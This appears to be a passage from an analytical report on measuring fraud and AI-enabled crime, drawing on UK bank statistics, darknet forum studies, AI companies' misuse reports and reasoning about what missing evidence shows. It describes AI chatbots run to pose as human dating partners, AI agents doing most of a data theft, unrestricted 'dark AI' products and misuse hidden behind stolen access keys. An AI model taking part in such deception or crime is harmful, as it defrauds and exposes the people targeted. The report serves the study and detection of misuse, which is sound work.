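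The figure of 855,000, by contrast, is probably too high. It comes from about 40 people, which is too many for chance to explain the gap between it and the other estimates. But 71% of them said they had got all or most of their money back, while the banks that had figures had reimbursed only 11% of disputed payments. Many respondents were probably describing something else, such as a card payment to a shop that never delivered.

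The regulator concluded that there were at least tens of thousands of APP scams a year and possibly hundreds of thousands. The industry counted 1,487,000 card frauds for 2015.

### Why banks counted some frauds and not others

Which? attributed the difference to who bore the losses. Banks took most of the losses from unauthorised payments, and card companies had rules for passing the cost of a bad payment from one bank to another. Banks therefore monitored these frauds closely, and the industry's yearly statistics concentrated on them. When a customer had sent the money herself, neither bank lost anything. Which? had an interest in this argument because it was campaigning to make banks pay, but the figures fit it well. In 2015 the industry counted about 6,000 cheque frauds but did not count APP scams, which were at least seven times as common.

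The lack of a count was part of the reason customers continued to bear the losses. In 2016, the Payment Systems Regulator declined to make banks liable, partly because the evidence it had collected was too weak to justify the change. Because banks were not liable, they had little reason to collect better evidence.

APP scams are harder to count than card fraud because counting them means judging the recipient's intentions. A customer whose card has been cloned can say for certain that she didn't make the payment, but a customer who paid for a motorhome that never arrived may have dealt with a thief or just an unreliable seller. This difficulty may explain why the early figures were poor, but it doesn't explain why most of the big banks had none, since the few that had figures had managed to sort their cases.

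Pressure from a regulator was also enough to get banks to count losses they weren't liable for. The industry agreed to collect and publish statistics, and UK Finance released the first in November 2017, seven years before banks had to refund victims. They showed 19,370 cases and £101 million of losses in the first half of 2017.

The detection lag was at least two years, because the Financial Ombudsman Service had already published a review in 2015 of cases in which callers tricked people into moving their money. The lag was nine years if measured from the opening of Faster Payments.

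The first counts were also a poor guide to growth. In the bank records of 2016, about 5% of APP scams involved a criminal diverting a payment meant for a genuine payee. Out of 48,000 scams, that would be about 2,400 a year. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) gives about 41,500 such cases on personal accounts for 2020. The pandemic probably helped fraudsters, but a 17-fold rise in four or five years is hard to believe. Much of it must come from better counting. UK Finance starts its published series in 2020 because it has no comparable figures for earlier years.

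The definitions leave no obvious place for a card payment to a criminal's fake shop. The cardholder was tricked but did authorise the payment, so it isn't unauthorised card fraud, and it isn't a push payment either. Even so, card rules often let the victim get the money back.

### After banks became liable

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Pay.UK, the company that runs Faster Payments, says 89% of losses covered by the rules are refunded, up from about 65% (*Pay.UK discusses why data sharing is key in tackling authorised push payment fraud*, 2026).

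The new refund rules give victims a strong reason to tell their bank, but they don't seem to have brought in many previously unreported cases in their first full year. The number of cases rose by 7% in 2025, to 248,070. A jump in reporting should be easiest to see in purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, because the average loss is only £671 and some victims might not have bothered to report it before. Banks returned 62% of the money lost to purchase scams in 2024 and 78% in 2025, yet the number of these cases rose by only 5%. A possible reason is that a voluntary code had already led many banks to pay refunds.

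The increase was larger in the next set of figures. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports 138,345 APP cases in the first half of 2026, 25% more than a year earlier, with losses up 22% to £316 million. These percentages imply about 110,700 cases and £259 million in the first half of 2025. Subtracting those first-half figures from the annual totals leaves about 137,400 cases and £317 million for the second half of 2025, almost the same as in the first half of 2026. So most of the 25% rise had happened by the end of 2025. If Christmas shopping raises the figures in the second half of every year, though, the underlying trend in 2026 was still upward.

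Those half-year figures reached the press almost five months after the period ended, while ONS takes 16 weeks. Banks know about the losses much sooner, since they close 82% of refund claims within five business days.

The regulator's evidence seems to conflict with UK Finance's. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes an independent review which found that the refund rules reduced losses in their first year, while UK Finance reports that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Part of the difference is scope. UK Finance includes international transfers, which the refund rules don't cover, and losses on those rose by 40%, to £69.6 million. But losses through Faster Payments also rose, by 20%, so scope can't fully explain the difference.

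Delays in recording may also contribute. UK Finance records a loss when the bank confirms the fraud, which can be years after the first payment, whereas victims have to claim a refund within 13 months of paying. Investment scams caused the largest losses in 2025, at £221.5 million, up 40% from 2024, and UK Finance warns that many of them probably began earlier. Romance scams are also slow, averaging 9.7 payments each. A rise in losses from either type of scam may therefore reflect criminal activity from a year or two before.

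Liability could bias the count in a new way, because a bank may have to reimburse a claim it classifies as a scam but not one it classifies as a dispute with a seller. Customers have the opposite incentive. No published figures show how often these incentives change a claim's classification.

### How long companies take to notice

A company may take days or years to notice a crime against it, depending on the crime. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about frauds that people commit against their own employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2024* covers 1,921 cases from 138 countries, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The sample includes only frauds that an examiner had investigated, so it misses those nobody has noticed, and the typical delay for all workplace fraud is presumably longer.

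Companies now find intruders in their computer systems much faster than they used to. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median time from an intruder's arrival to detection was 11 days in its 2024 cases, compared with 416 days in 2011. Some of that improvement comes from ransomware gangs, who announce themselves. The median was five days when the attacker told the victim and 26 when an outsider such as the police did. Mandiant's sample includes only organisations that knew they had a problem and could afford to hire it, so it leaves out small firms with undiscovered intruders.

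These delays make a big difference when a method is spreading quickly. Suppose offences double every six months and the time to discovery follows the exponential pattern used earlier. With a median delay of 12 months, companies would discover crimes at a third of the rate at which offenders commit them. With a median of 11 days, they would discover them at 94% of that rate. A new way of breaking into networks should therefore appear in the records of firms like Mandiant long before a new way of falsifying expenses appears anywhere.

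Insurers learn of a crime later still, because a firm can't claim for a break-in until it discovers it. The cost may then keep growing for years if customers sue over stolen data. Suppose an intruder enters a company's network in November 2025, the company discovers this in February 2026 and tells its insurer in March, and customers sue in 2027. The insurer can count the incident in March 2026, but it won't know the full loss until the lawsuit ends.

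Insurance records also depend on liability, as bank records did before 2017. They include only firms that bought a policy, and a firm may not report a loss smaller than the amount it must pay itself. Cover for payments that staff were tricked into making is often limited or an optional extra, so a large loss from this kind of fraud can leave little trace in claims.

### AI's share of the losses

UK Finance sorts APP cases into eight types according to the story the criminal tells, and has no category for AI. Ruth's case would fit these types badly even without the cloned voice. "Impersonation: other" covers criminals who claim to represent an organisation, such as a utility company. A bank would probably file a case with a fake grandson there because no other type fits better.

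Banks mostly lack the information they would need to record whether a fraud involved AI. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) describes the contact between criminal and victim before a payment as "invisible to our sector". Banks ask victims where the scam started, and UK Finance publishes the answers, but the share of cases whose origin banks couldn't establish rose from 1% in 2022 to 11% in 2025, and from 4% to 24% by value.

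The growth in cases of unknown origin also distorts the trend. The share of all cases that started online appears to have fallen from 78% to 66% over those three years, but among cases with a known origin it fell only from 79% to 74%.

The 2026 annual report discusses AI only in a foreword by two of its sponsors, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection software to banks. They write that criminals use AI to craft convincing impersonation scams and to get past identity checks with deepfakes, but they don't estimate how often. BioCatch reports a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025, based on data from nine British financial institutions with over 100 million accounts. UK Finance's count of confirmed APP cases rose by 7% that year. Banks may have blocked most of the extra attempts before they led to losses. But BioCatch sells software that detects scam attempts, the foreword doesn't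 define an attempt, and the 62% figure covers scams with and without AI.

In its press release, UK Finance (2026) quotes a Nasdaq Verafin adviser who says criminals are exploiting advances like AI to drive a surge in authorised fraud. UK Finance itself attributes the growth in investment scams to fraudulent adverts and social media posts.

Journalists and campaigners then inferred AI use from these figures. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* treated the fact that two thirds of cases began online as a sign of AI use, but selling fake concert tickets on an online marketplace doesn't require AI. Which? (2026) cited the sharp rise in scam payments within the same bank and to foreign accounts as a sign of "AI-driven scams". It also noted that the refund rules don't cover these payments, which suggests a simpler explanation, that criminals are moving to routes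 where banks have less reason to stop them.

The breakdown by type is more useful, because cloned voices and faces should affect some types more than others. The table compares 2025 with 2021, when APP losses peaked.

| Type of APP scam | Cases, 2021 | Cases, 2025 | Losses, 2021 | Losses, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | 99,733 | 175,809 | £64.1m | £118.1m |
| Advance fee | 20,495 | 24,080 | £32.1m | £58.4m |
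| Investment | 12,074 | 14,893 | £171.7m | £221.5m |
| Romance | 3,270 | 6,335 | £30.9m | £39.2m |
| Impersonation of police or bank staff | 29,406 | 6,016 | £137.3m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | 26,227 | 18,435 | £77.5m | £36.9m |
| Invoice and mandate | 4,330 | 2,305 | £56.7m | £41.3m |
| Impersonation of a company's boss | 461 | 197 | £12.7m | £5.6m |

Every kind of impersonation fraud has declined in the years since voice cloning became cheap. Cases of criminals posing as the police or the victim's bank are down by 80%. UK Finance credits public warnings and the messages customers see as they make a payment. AI may have made the remaining calls more convincing, but if so, other changes outweighed that effect.

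The figures also put a rough upper limit on AI's role in some kinds of fraud. Banks confirmed 197 scams in 2025 in which a criminal posed as a company's boss, with £5.6 million lost, so AI played a part in at most that many confirmed cases of this kind. Some companies will not have reported scams, and a large fraud against a multinational may go through a bank in another country and so not be counted. Still, with so few confirmed cases, it seems unlikely that deepfaked executives are a widespread problem in Britain.

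Telephone banking is a better test, because the person deceived works for the bank. The bank usually bears the loss and may well have a recording of the call. Some banks use voice recognition to identify customers, which a good clone might defeat. Telephone banking fraud fell from 10,495 cases in 2016 to 2,904 in 2025, when losses were the lowest ever reported. Part of the fall is due to fewer people banking by phone, but cloned voices had not caused a large wave of these frauds by the end of 2025.

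The evidence is similar for criminals who open card accounts in other people's names, a crime that faked documents and faces might make easier. Banks recorded 21,141 such cases in 2025, 13% fewer than the year before. This is weaker evidence about deepfakes in general, because a criminal who opens an account only to receive stolen money causes no loss in this category.

None of this puts an upper limit on AI's share of investment scams, where the losses are largest. The closest figure to a measured share comes from Report Fraud, which received AI-related reports of £9.6 million in losses in the year to March 2026, equal to about 1.7% of the APP losses that banks recorded in 2025. This ratio is crude because some of those victims will have paid by card or in cryptocurrency, and many other victims won't have recognised the AI.

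*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, asks who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks a customer's AI agent into paying. Ruth authorised her transfer, while a thief with a stolen card has no authority to pay. If Ruth had told an agent to buy a washing machine and it had paid a fake shop, the payment would fall somewhere between the two. Until regulators decide, one bank might record the loss as unauthorised fraud, another as an APP scam, and a third as a dispute with a seller, which would leave it out of the fraud figures.

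## Offender forums and AI companies' reports

Unlike banks and victims, offenders know whether they used AI, and the company that runs the model may know too. Criminal forums and AI companies' reports could therefore show a new method before any victim reports it. AI companies published fraud cases before IC3 published its first AI count in April 2026, but the documented lead is under a year. The forum studies have no clear lead over the IC3 count, although many of the posts they draw on are years older.

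### AI on a darknet forum

Dread is a discussion forum on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. It works like Reddit, with separate communities for different subjects, and members discuss illegal trade that they carry out elsewhere. For *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments made between February 2018 and January 2026, from about 51,000 accounts in nine communities concerned with fraud. To choose the communities, they started with the main one on fraud and the 20 others that its members mentioned most, then left out general discussion boards, the help desks of illegal marketplaces and communities with fewer than 100 posts.

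Sundriyal and colleagues searched this text for 32 AI-related expressions, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "voice cloning", and found at least one in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3% of the total. Of those, 83 date from the 58 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a rate of 1.4 a month. They report a rate of 29.1 a month after the release.

That later rate is based on 35 months, but December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months. Dividing by 38 gives 26.8 mentions a month, a 19-fold rise rather than a 20-fold one. Either the published rate is slightly too high or the data stop in October 2025.

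Growth in forum activity can't explain most of the rise. Activity peaked at about 7,500 posts and comments a month, and even if every month after ChatGPT's release had matched that peak, average activity would have been only about five times higher than before. New vocabulary explains some of the rest, since 375 of the matches are for the name "ChatGPT", which nobody could have used before the product existed.

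Most of the mentions came from the community on hacking.

| Subject | AI mentions before ChatGPT's release | AI mentions after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | 14 | 668 |
| Stolen card data (two communities) | 6 | 90 |
| Fraud techniques (two communities) | 58 | 228 |
| False identity documents (two communities) | 5 | 25 |
| Defrauding banks | 0 | 3 |
| Money laundering | 0 | 5 |

Members of the bank fraud community first mentioned AI in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and members of the money laundering community first did so in February 2025, 27 months after the release. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that watching the hacking and technique communities gives early warning of methods that may later reach the people carrying out fraud. They offer the two delays as a preliminary estimate of how early that warning comes.

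Three mentions in one community and five in the other are far too few for that. If members of the bank community were equally likely to mention AI at any point in the 38 months, the chance that all three mentions would fall after month 18 is (20/38)³, or about 15%. The same calculation for the laundering community gives (11/38)⁵, or about 0.2%, if its five mentions were independent. But all five are comments rather than opening posts, so they may come from a single conversation, in which case the chance is 11/38, or 29%.

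One false match would also matter with numbers this small. The list of expressions includes "Gemini" because it is the name of a Google chatbot, but it is also the name of a cryptocurrency exchange that money launderers have good reason to discuss. The researchers narrowed ambiguous terms and checked samples of the matches, so they may have avoided this error.

The larger problem is that forum posts about AI are poor evidence of its use. A member who asks whether a chatbot could write a phishing email may never send one, and a member who uses a chatbot every day may see no reason to mention it. Even if the dates are right, the people discussing how to defraud banks first mentioned AI later than British fraud victims did.

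### Reading the threads

Hughes and colleagues read forum members' conversations to find out what they were doing with AI. The conversations came from CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. A keyword search found 808,526 threads. They kept the 97,895 that began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025, and used software to sort them into topics. Two researchers then read and classified about 3,200 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

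The keywords included "prompt" and "model", so many of those 97,895 threads have little to do with AI. No AI topic had more than 100 new threads in any month. These monthly counts are probably too low, because the software failed to assign 44% of the threads on one site's dedicated AI boards to any topic.

Researchers studying offender forums found that AI was mostly helping people who already ran bulk schemes with tiny returns. Forum members used it to fill websites with articles that earn advertising money, to write e-books, and to make social media bots look more human. Some romance scammers used it to hold more conversations at once. In hacking and malware, skilled members used chatbots to save time on ordinary programming, while beginners gained little and went on using ready-made tools.

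"Dark AI" products, chatbots marketed as having no safety restrictions, attracted a lot of discussion. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access but hardly any accounts of successful use. People who said they were the developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was only an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot.

The case that AI has caused little disruption depends partly on what researchers have not found on the forums. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had made technical cybercrime much easier, somebody would by now be selling tools and guides there, as happened with earlier methods. This is a good argument about people who make money by selling to other criminals, but it is weaker for a group that steals data itself, which has nothing to gain from explaining its method to competitors. Hughes and colleagues also note that they could not see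 private or invitation-only groups.

Forum users may also discuss a method less once it works. Threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the practice had started to work and there was less to discuss. If they are right, counts of AI mentions are most useful in a method's first months and can fall while its use grows.

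The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Anthropic's model Claude for programming, mostly to write ordinary software for illegal businesses. Many then complained that they couldn't sell what they had made. Members also increasingly discussed "farms" of mobile phones that make fake accounts look real. The researchers still found no major change in the technical side of cybercrime.

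Evidence from outside the forums looks different. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, a period much of which overlaps with the later forum data. They included thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One suspected affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

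The finding of little disruption therefore holds for people who post on open forums, and it would be a mistake to extend it to the most capable criminals. The software company's customers could presumably discover that somebody had taken their data, but they could not see that an AI agent had done it.

### What AI companies have published

OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse of its models in early 2024, and Anthropic and Google now publish similar reports. These are mostly case studies, so the number of cases depends largely on how many each company chose to write up.

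The scam cases are the closest to what police and complaint centres count. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) has ten cases, including an apparent "task scam" run from Cambodia. In task scams, fraudsters typically offer money for simple online work and then find reasons for the worker to pay them. The October edition describes a Cambodian scam network that was using AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has eight case studies, three on scams and four on covert influence operations. In August 2026 the company banned accounts belonging to another Cambodian operation, which ran romance, investment and fake police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

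Anthropic (2025) described four fraud cases that August: a romance scam bot, an online shop for stolen cards, a service that created fake identities, and a criminal who used AI to sort stolen data and profile victims.

The largest scam case Anthropic has published is from April 2026. A Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play most of the people users could talk to. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 real people. The studio advertised the service as entirely human and hired real people, roughly one for every three AI characters, to reassure suspicious users on video calls. Users paid for messages with coins they bought in the app.

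IC3 labelled only 626 romance fraud complaints as AI-related in the whole of 2025, while a single operation reached about 25,000 people in a fortnight. The two figures measure different things, because many of those people may have lost little or nothing, and someone who spent $20 on messages may never think of it as fraud. For the same reasons, most of the scheme would never reach a complaint centre, although Anthropic could count its messages (about 2.36 million).

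Google's reports deal mainly with hacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers, who had previously used AI only to work faster, had begun to use malware that calls on AI while it runs. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use. Google's evidence is broader than that of a company that sees only its own chatbot, because it also includes break-ins that Mandiant investigated.

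Google has also reported an attacker with a "zero-day exploit", a way to attack software through a flaw its maker doesn't yet know about. Google believes the attacker developed it with AI and planned to use it widely, and that its intervention may have prevented the attack. If it did, there were no victims to report it, and the case will never appear in official figures.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closest to a count. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account was given a risk score based on who the user appeared to be, how much the AI contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

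Guru and colleagues present this as evidence that more people are using AI for cyber operations and that what they do is becoming riskier. A change in shares can't show that the number of users is growing. The evidence for growing risk is better, because more of the later accounts were trying to do things that make sense only inside a victim's network. But the 832 are a subset of the banned accounts, chosen because investigators had enough detail to classify what the users did, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

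Accounts are not people, either. In another Anthropic case, two Iranian units ran 16 accounts between them.

### How the companies' cases differ from the rest

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators find cases through detection software, its enforcement team, tips from partners and public sources. The published cases have been through several stages of selection.

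Because a company sees only the use of its own models, it may miss parts of a scheme that uses several. The dating app studio used Claude for most conversations, another company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. OpenAI has found the same pattern since at least 2025, when its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* described operators who appeared to be using another American laboratory's models as well.

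A company searching its own records finds only the misuse it knows how to recognise. The dating app studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, and no single conversation revealed that users were being deceived into paying. Criminals who use stolen access keys are even harder to spot, because their requests appear under the legitimate customer's name.

The company then decides what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. The cases can show that a method exists, but a reader who treated them as a representative sample would wrongly conclude that most misuse of AI is elaborate. The company also has mixed motives, since an impressive case shows both how well its investigators work and how its product can cause harm. Hughes and colleagues similarly complain that security firms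 have an incentive to present a few experiments as a major trend.

The number of published cases can rise while misuse falls, if a company gets better at finding it. Suppose there are 200 scam operations on a company's model in one year and its staff find 10% of them, or 20 cases. The next year the company hires more investigators and the number of operations falls to 100, but staff find 30% of them, or 30 cases.

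The reports contain little about how long misuse went on before anyone noticed. Anthropic gives a two-week window for the dating apps but no starting date. One of the few cases with a starting date involved a Russian group that used Claude to write software for attack drones. The group began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers cases up to August, so detection took at most three and a half months. A politically motivated hacking campaign ran for a month using stolen keys.

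Like the court averages, these times leave out the slowest cases, because nobody has found those operations yet.

### Did these sources lead?

Whether the forum evidence came before the official count depends on whether one uses the date of the evidence or the date of publication. IC3's first AI count, published in April 2026, covers complaints from January 2025 onwards. The surge in AI mentions on Dread began in December 2022, about two years before the first complaint in that count. But Sundriyal and colleagues published their study in November 2026, seven months after the FBI published the count. The CrimeBB study is also from 2026, and the version with the July data came out after the count.

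| Source | Evidence | Published | Compared with IC3's first AI count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Task scam from Cambodia | June 2025 | 10 months before |
| Anthropic | Four fraud cases | August 2025 | 8 months before |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Malware that uses AI as it runs | November 2025 | 5 months before |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Surge in forum mentions from December 2022 | November 2026 | 7 months after |

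OpenAI's ten-month lead is a minimum, because it had been publishing threat reports since early 2024 and may have reported a scam before June 2025. All these leads are measured against the American label for AI, which was introduced late, so they overstate how early the companies were. British victims first mentioned suspected AI in 2023, before any of OpenAI's threat reports, so the companies were not ahead of victims. They mainly provided confirmation, because they could see the AI being used, while victims could only suspect it.

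Journalists and security firms that read the forums can warn the public before academic studies appear. They did so with dark AI, which got heavy press coverage more than a year before IC3's count. But the warning was mostly wrong, since there is little sign that the products helped anyone commit crimes. The forum members who moved on to ordinary chatbots for bulk content got much less attention.

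The forums also revealed little about the AI methods that victims recognise most easily. Threads on voice cloning stayed at a low, steady level in the CrimeBB data from late 2022 to the end of 2025. Discussion of deepfakes in frauds against companies consisted mostly of reactions to news stories, which were themselves based on information from victims and insurers. A few people described using cloned voices, including one who claimed in early 2025 to answer customers with a real-time clone while selling deepfaked content. Victims' reports from 2023 would have been more informative about cloned-voice fraud like Ruth's.

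The AI companies may keep their lead over official statistics, but it's unlikely to grow much while they publish only a few times a year. Anthropic's September report includes operations it stopped as long ago as December 2025, so some cases took about nine months to appear. A complaint made to IC3 in 2025 took between three and 15 months to appear in the annual figures. Anthropic published the dating app case about five months after the fortnight it describes. IC3's figures for complaints made in April 2026 should come out around April 2027, about seven months after Anthropic's report, and are likely to include few of the apps' 25,000 users.

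## What missing evidence can show about AI misuse

IC3 had no AI count before 2026, British banks still have no AI category, and the Crime Survey's published results don't separate cloned voices from real ones. If a source like these shows no cases of a method, that counts against a claim of misuse only in proportion to the detection probability, which is the chance that the source would have shown cases by now if offenders were using the method at a stated scale.

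### How far a blank should move an opinion

Suppose half of 100 claims of the form "criminals are using this method on this scale" are true. A source with a 20% chance of detecting each true claim would record cases for 10 of the 50 true ones. That leaves 90 claims with no recorded cases, of which 40 are true, so finding no cases lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 44%. If the chance of detection were 95%, only 2.5 of the 52.5 claims with no recorded cases would be true, or about 5%.

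In general, if p is the starting probability and D the detection probability, then

probability after a blank = p(1 − D) / (p(1 − D) + 1 − p)

| Detection probability | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

If one person starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a form of AI misuse is occurring and another thinks there is a 90% chance, they will still disagree after a good source records no cases of it. When people disagree about what sparse records show, the cause is often their different starting probabilities.

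The scale of a claim matters as much as the source in judging what missing evidence shows. Missing evidence cannot refute the claim that criminals use cloned voices, because a single case would make it true. But a survey with the right question could refute the claim that criminals used cloned voices in 100,000 frauds in England and Wales last year.

Finding no cases in several sources is weaker evidence that a criminal method is not in use when the sources can all miss it for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% probability that a method is in use, and that police records, a complaint centre and a victim survey would each have a 40% chance of detecting it. If they miss cases for unrelated reasons, finding nothing in all three lowers the probability to about 18%. But all three depend on victims noticing the method. If there is an even chance that no victim can recognise it, and each source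 has an 80% chance of detecting it when victims can, each source still has a 40% chance overall, but finding nothing in all three lowers the probability only to about 34%.

### The rule of three

If none of n randomly chosen people has suffered a crime, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a share r of the population are victims, the chance that a sample of n people contains none is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so any rate above 3/n would produce at least one case more than 95% of the time.

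If a survey interviews 30,000 people and finds no victims, the upper limit is one victim per 10,000 people, or about 5,000 among 50 million adults. That is far fewer than the 4.5 million frauds a year that ONS estimates, so finding no victims would be useful evidence.

The limit holds only if interviewers asked about the method and victims could tell that the offender had used it. If nobody asked, the survey gives no limit. If only one victim in ten could tell, the limit rises to 50,000. If victims were also half as likely as other people to agree to an interview, it rises to 100,000.

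The rule also applies only to random samples. IC3 receives about a million complaints a year, but if none of them mentioned some method, that would not show that fewer than three in a million victims had encountered it, because people choose whether to complain. The accounts that AI companies ban are not a random sample either.

### Three tests for a blank

When a source records no cases of a criminal method, interpreting that absence requires knowing whether the source had a category for the method, whether the person reporting the offence could tell it was used, and whether enough time had passed for cases to reach the source.

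If the answer to any of these questions is no, the probability of detection is zero, however many offences there are. If the answer is "partly", a large number of offences can still make detection likely. Suppose staff apply a new code to 80% of eligible reports, one victim in ten sees the method, half the cases have had time to reach the statistics, and victims report one offence in thirteen. Each offence then has about a 0.3% chance of appearing. A hundred offences would probably produce no recorded cases, while 10,000 would produce about 31. Finding no cases would then be good evidence against 10,000 offences, but finding 31 would be no evidence that only 31 had occurred.

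| Method | Category | Visible to the person reporting | Enough time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice-cloning scams | At IC3 and Report Fraud, but not in ONS or UK Finance figures | Sometimes | Yes |
| AI-written phishing | IC3's general AI label | Hardly ever | Yes |
| AI-assisted break-ins | In security agencies' warnings, rarely in crime codes | To investigators, if the tools are clumsy | Barely, for the current tools |
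| AI-aided biological attack | None needed for the attack itself | The attack, but not the AI or a failed plan | No |

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned review of the evidence, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite documented cases of voice-cloning scams in which fraudsters imitated executives and relatives, but they note that systematic data on how common such crimes are remains limited.

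In one cited study, listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. That doesn't justify multiplying the reported cases by five, because victims can discover the fraud after the call, as Ruth did three days later, while listeners in a laboratory have no similar chance to find out.

The fall in bank transfer scams by people posing as the police or bank staff is more useful evidence. It is a good reason to doubt that voice cloning has caused a large rise in these scams, though criminals may still be using it.

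People may not recognise phishing messages written by AI. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people mistook a chatbot's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. AI could therefore have written almost any share of phishing messages, even though IC3 labelled few phishing complaints as AI-related.

Bengio and colleagues nonetheless judge it very likely that AI has contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfakes. They reason that AI can clearly do the work and that several sources report attackers using it. These reasons support the view that AI has contributed, but they don't show how much.

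In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By 22 September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Experts had still not seen one in early November (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

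Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So the rise began around the time people were remarking on its absence, and an agency that monitors attacks daily took around two months to report it.

It would have been wrong to treat the quiet summer as refuting the warning. Someone who was 50% confident in the warning, and thought a real rise had a 20% chance of being visible by September, would have lowered their confidence to 44%, which looks about right in hindsight. The warning has come only partly true so far. The NCSC gave no count, and some of the AI-assisted attacks may have replaced ordinary ones. It also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that any typical attacker could get.

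The attacks were detected partly by luck, because the attackers used software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences, and it is "noisy", meaning easy to detect. The NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier. If they are, finding few attacks in autumn 2027 would be weaker evidence that attacks are rare than finding few in autumn 2026.

Doctors would notice a serious biological attack even if no database had a code for it, but they would not see that the attacker had used AI. Investigators could find that out only by examining what the attacker had typed. An abandoned plan, or an attempt that failed in private, would probably leave no public record.

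Legal limits and government secrecy also restrict the public evidence. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who test whether AI helps people make weapons often use harmless substitute tasks to avoid the risk of breaking national security laws or treaties, and that much of the relevant data is classified. Governments may know of cases that the public doesn't.

Researchers have run "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, and their results were generally not statistically significant. A later study found that AI gave substantial help with substitute tasks. The early results are weak evidence that AI doesn't help. If a small study has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, finding no effect would lower a 50% probability that the effect is real to about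 42%. Bengio and colleagues add that the early studies had small and possibly unrepresentative samples and that better models have quickly made them out of date.

### Quiet years and rare catastrophes

The rule of three applies to periods of time as well as to groups of people. Four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT. If no catastrophe of a given kind happened in those years, the true rate could still be as high as about three in four years, or one every 16 months.

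That is an upper limit, and few people would put the rate anywhere near it. But lower rates are just as hard to tell apart. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of four years without one is 96%. If it is 10% a year, the chance is still 66%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put about 59% on the lower one, up from 50%.

Even this calculation treats the four years as alike, though models were much weaker in 2023 than they are now. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The absence of a catastrophe in 2023 is close to irrelevant to the risk from current models. If only the last 18 months count, the upper limit rises to two catastrophes a year.

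Missing evidence can show more about fraud than about rare attacks, because there are millions of fraud offences. A method used in one fraud in a thousand would produce about 4,500 cases a year in England and Wales, so a good source could show it or rule it out fairly soon. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people amounts to an average of 1,000 deaths a year, but the records would usually show no deaths for years at a time.

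### A modest effect, or a warning that comes too late

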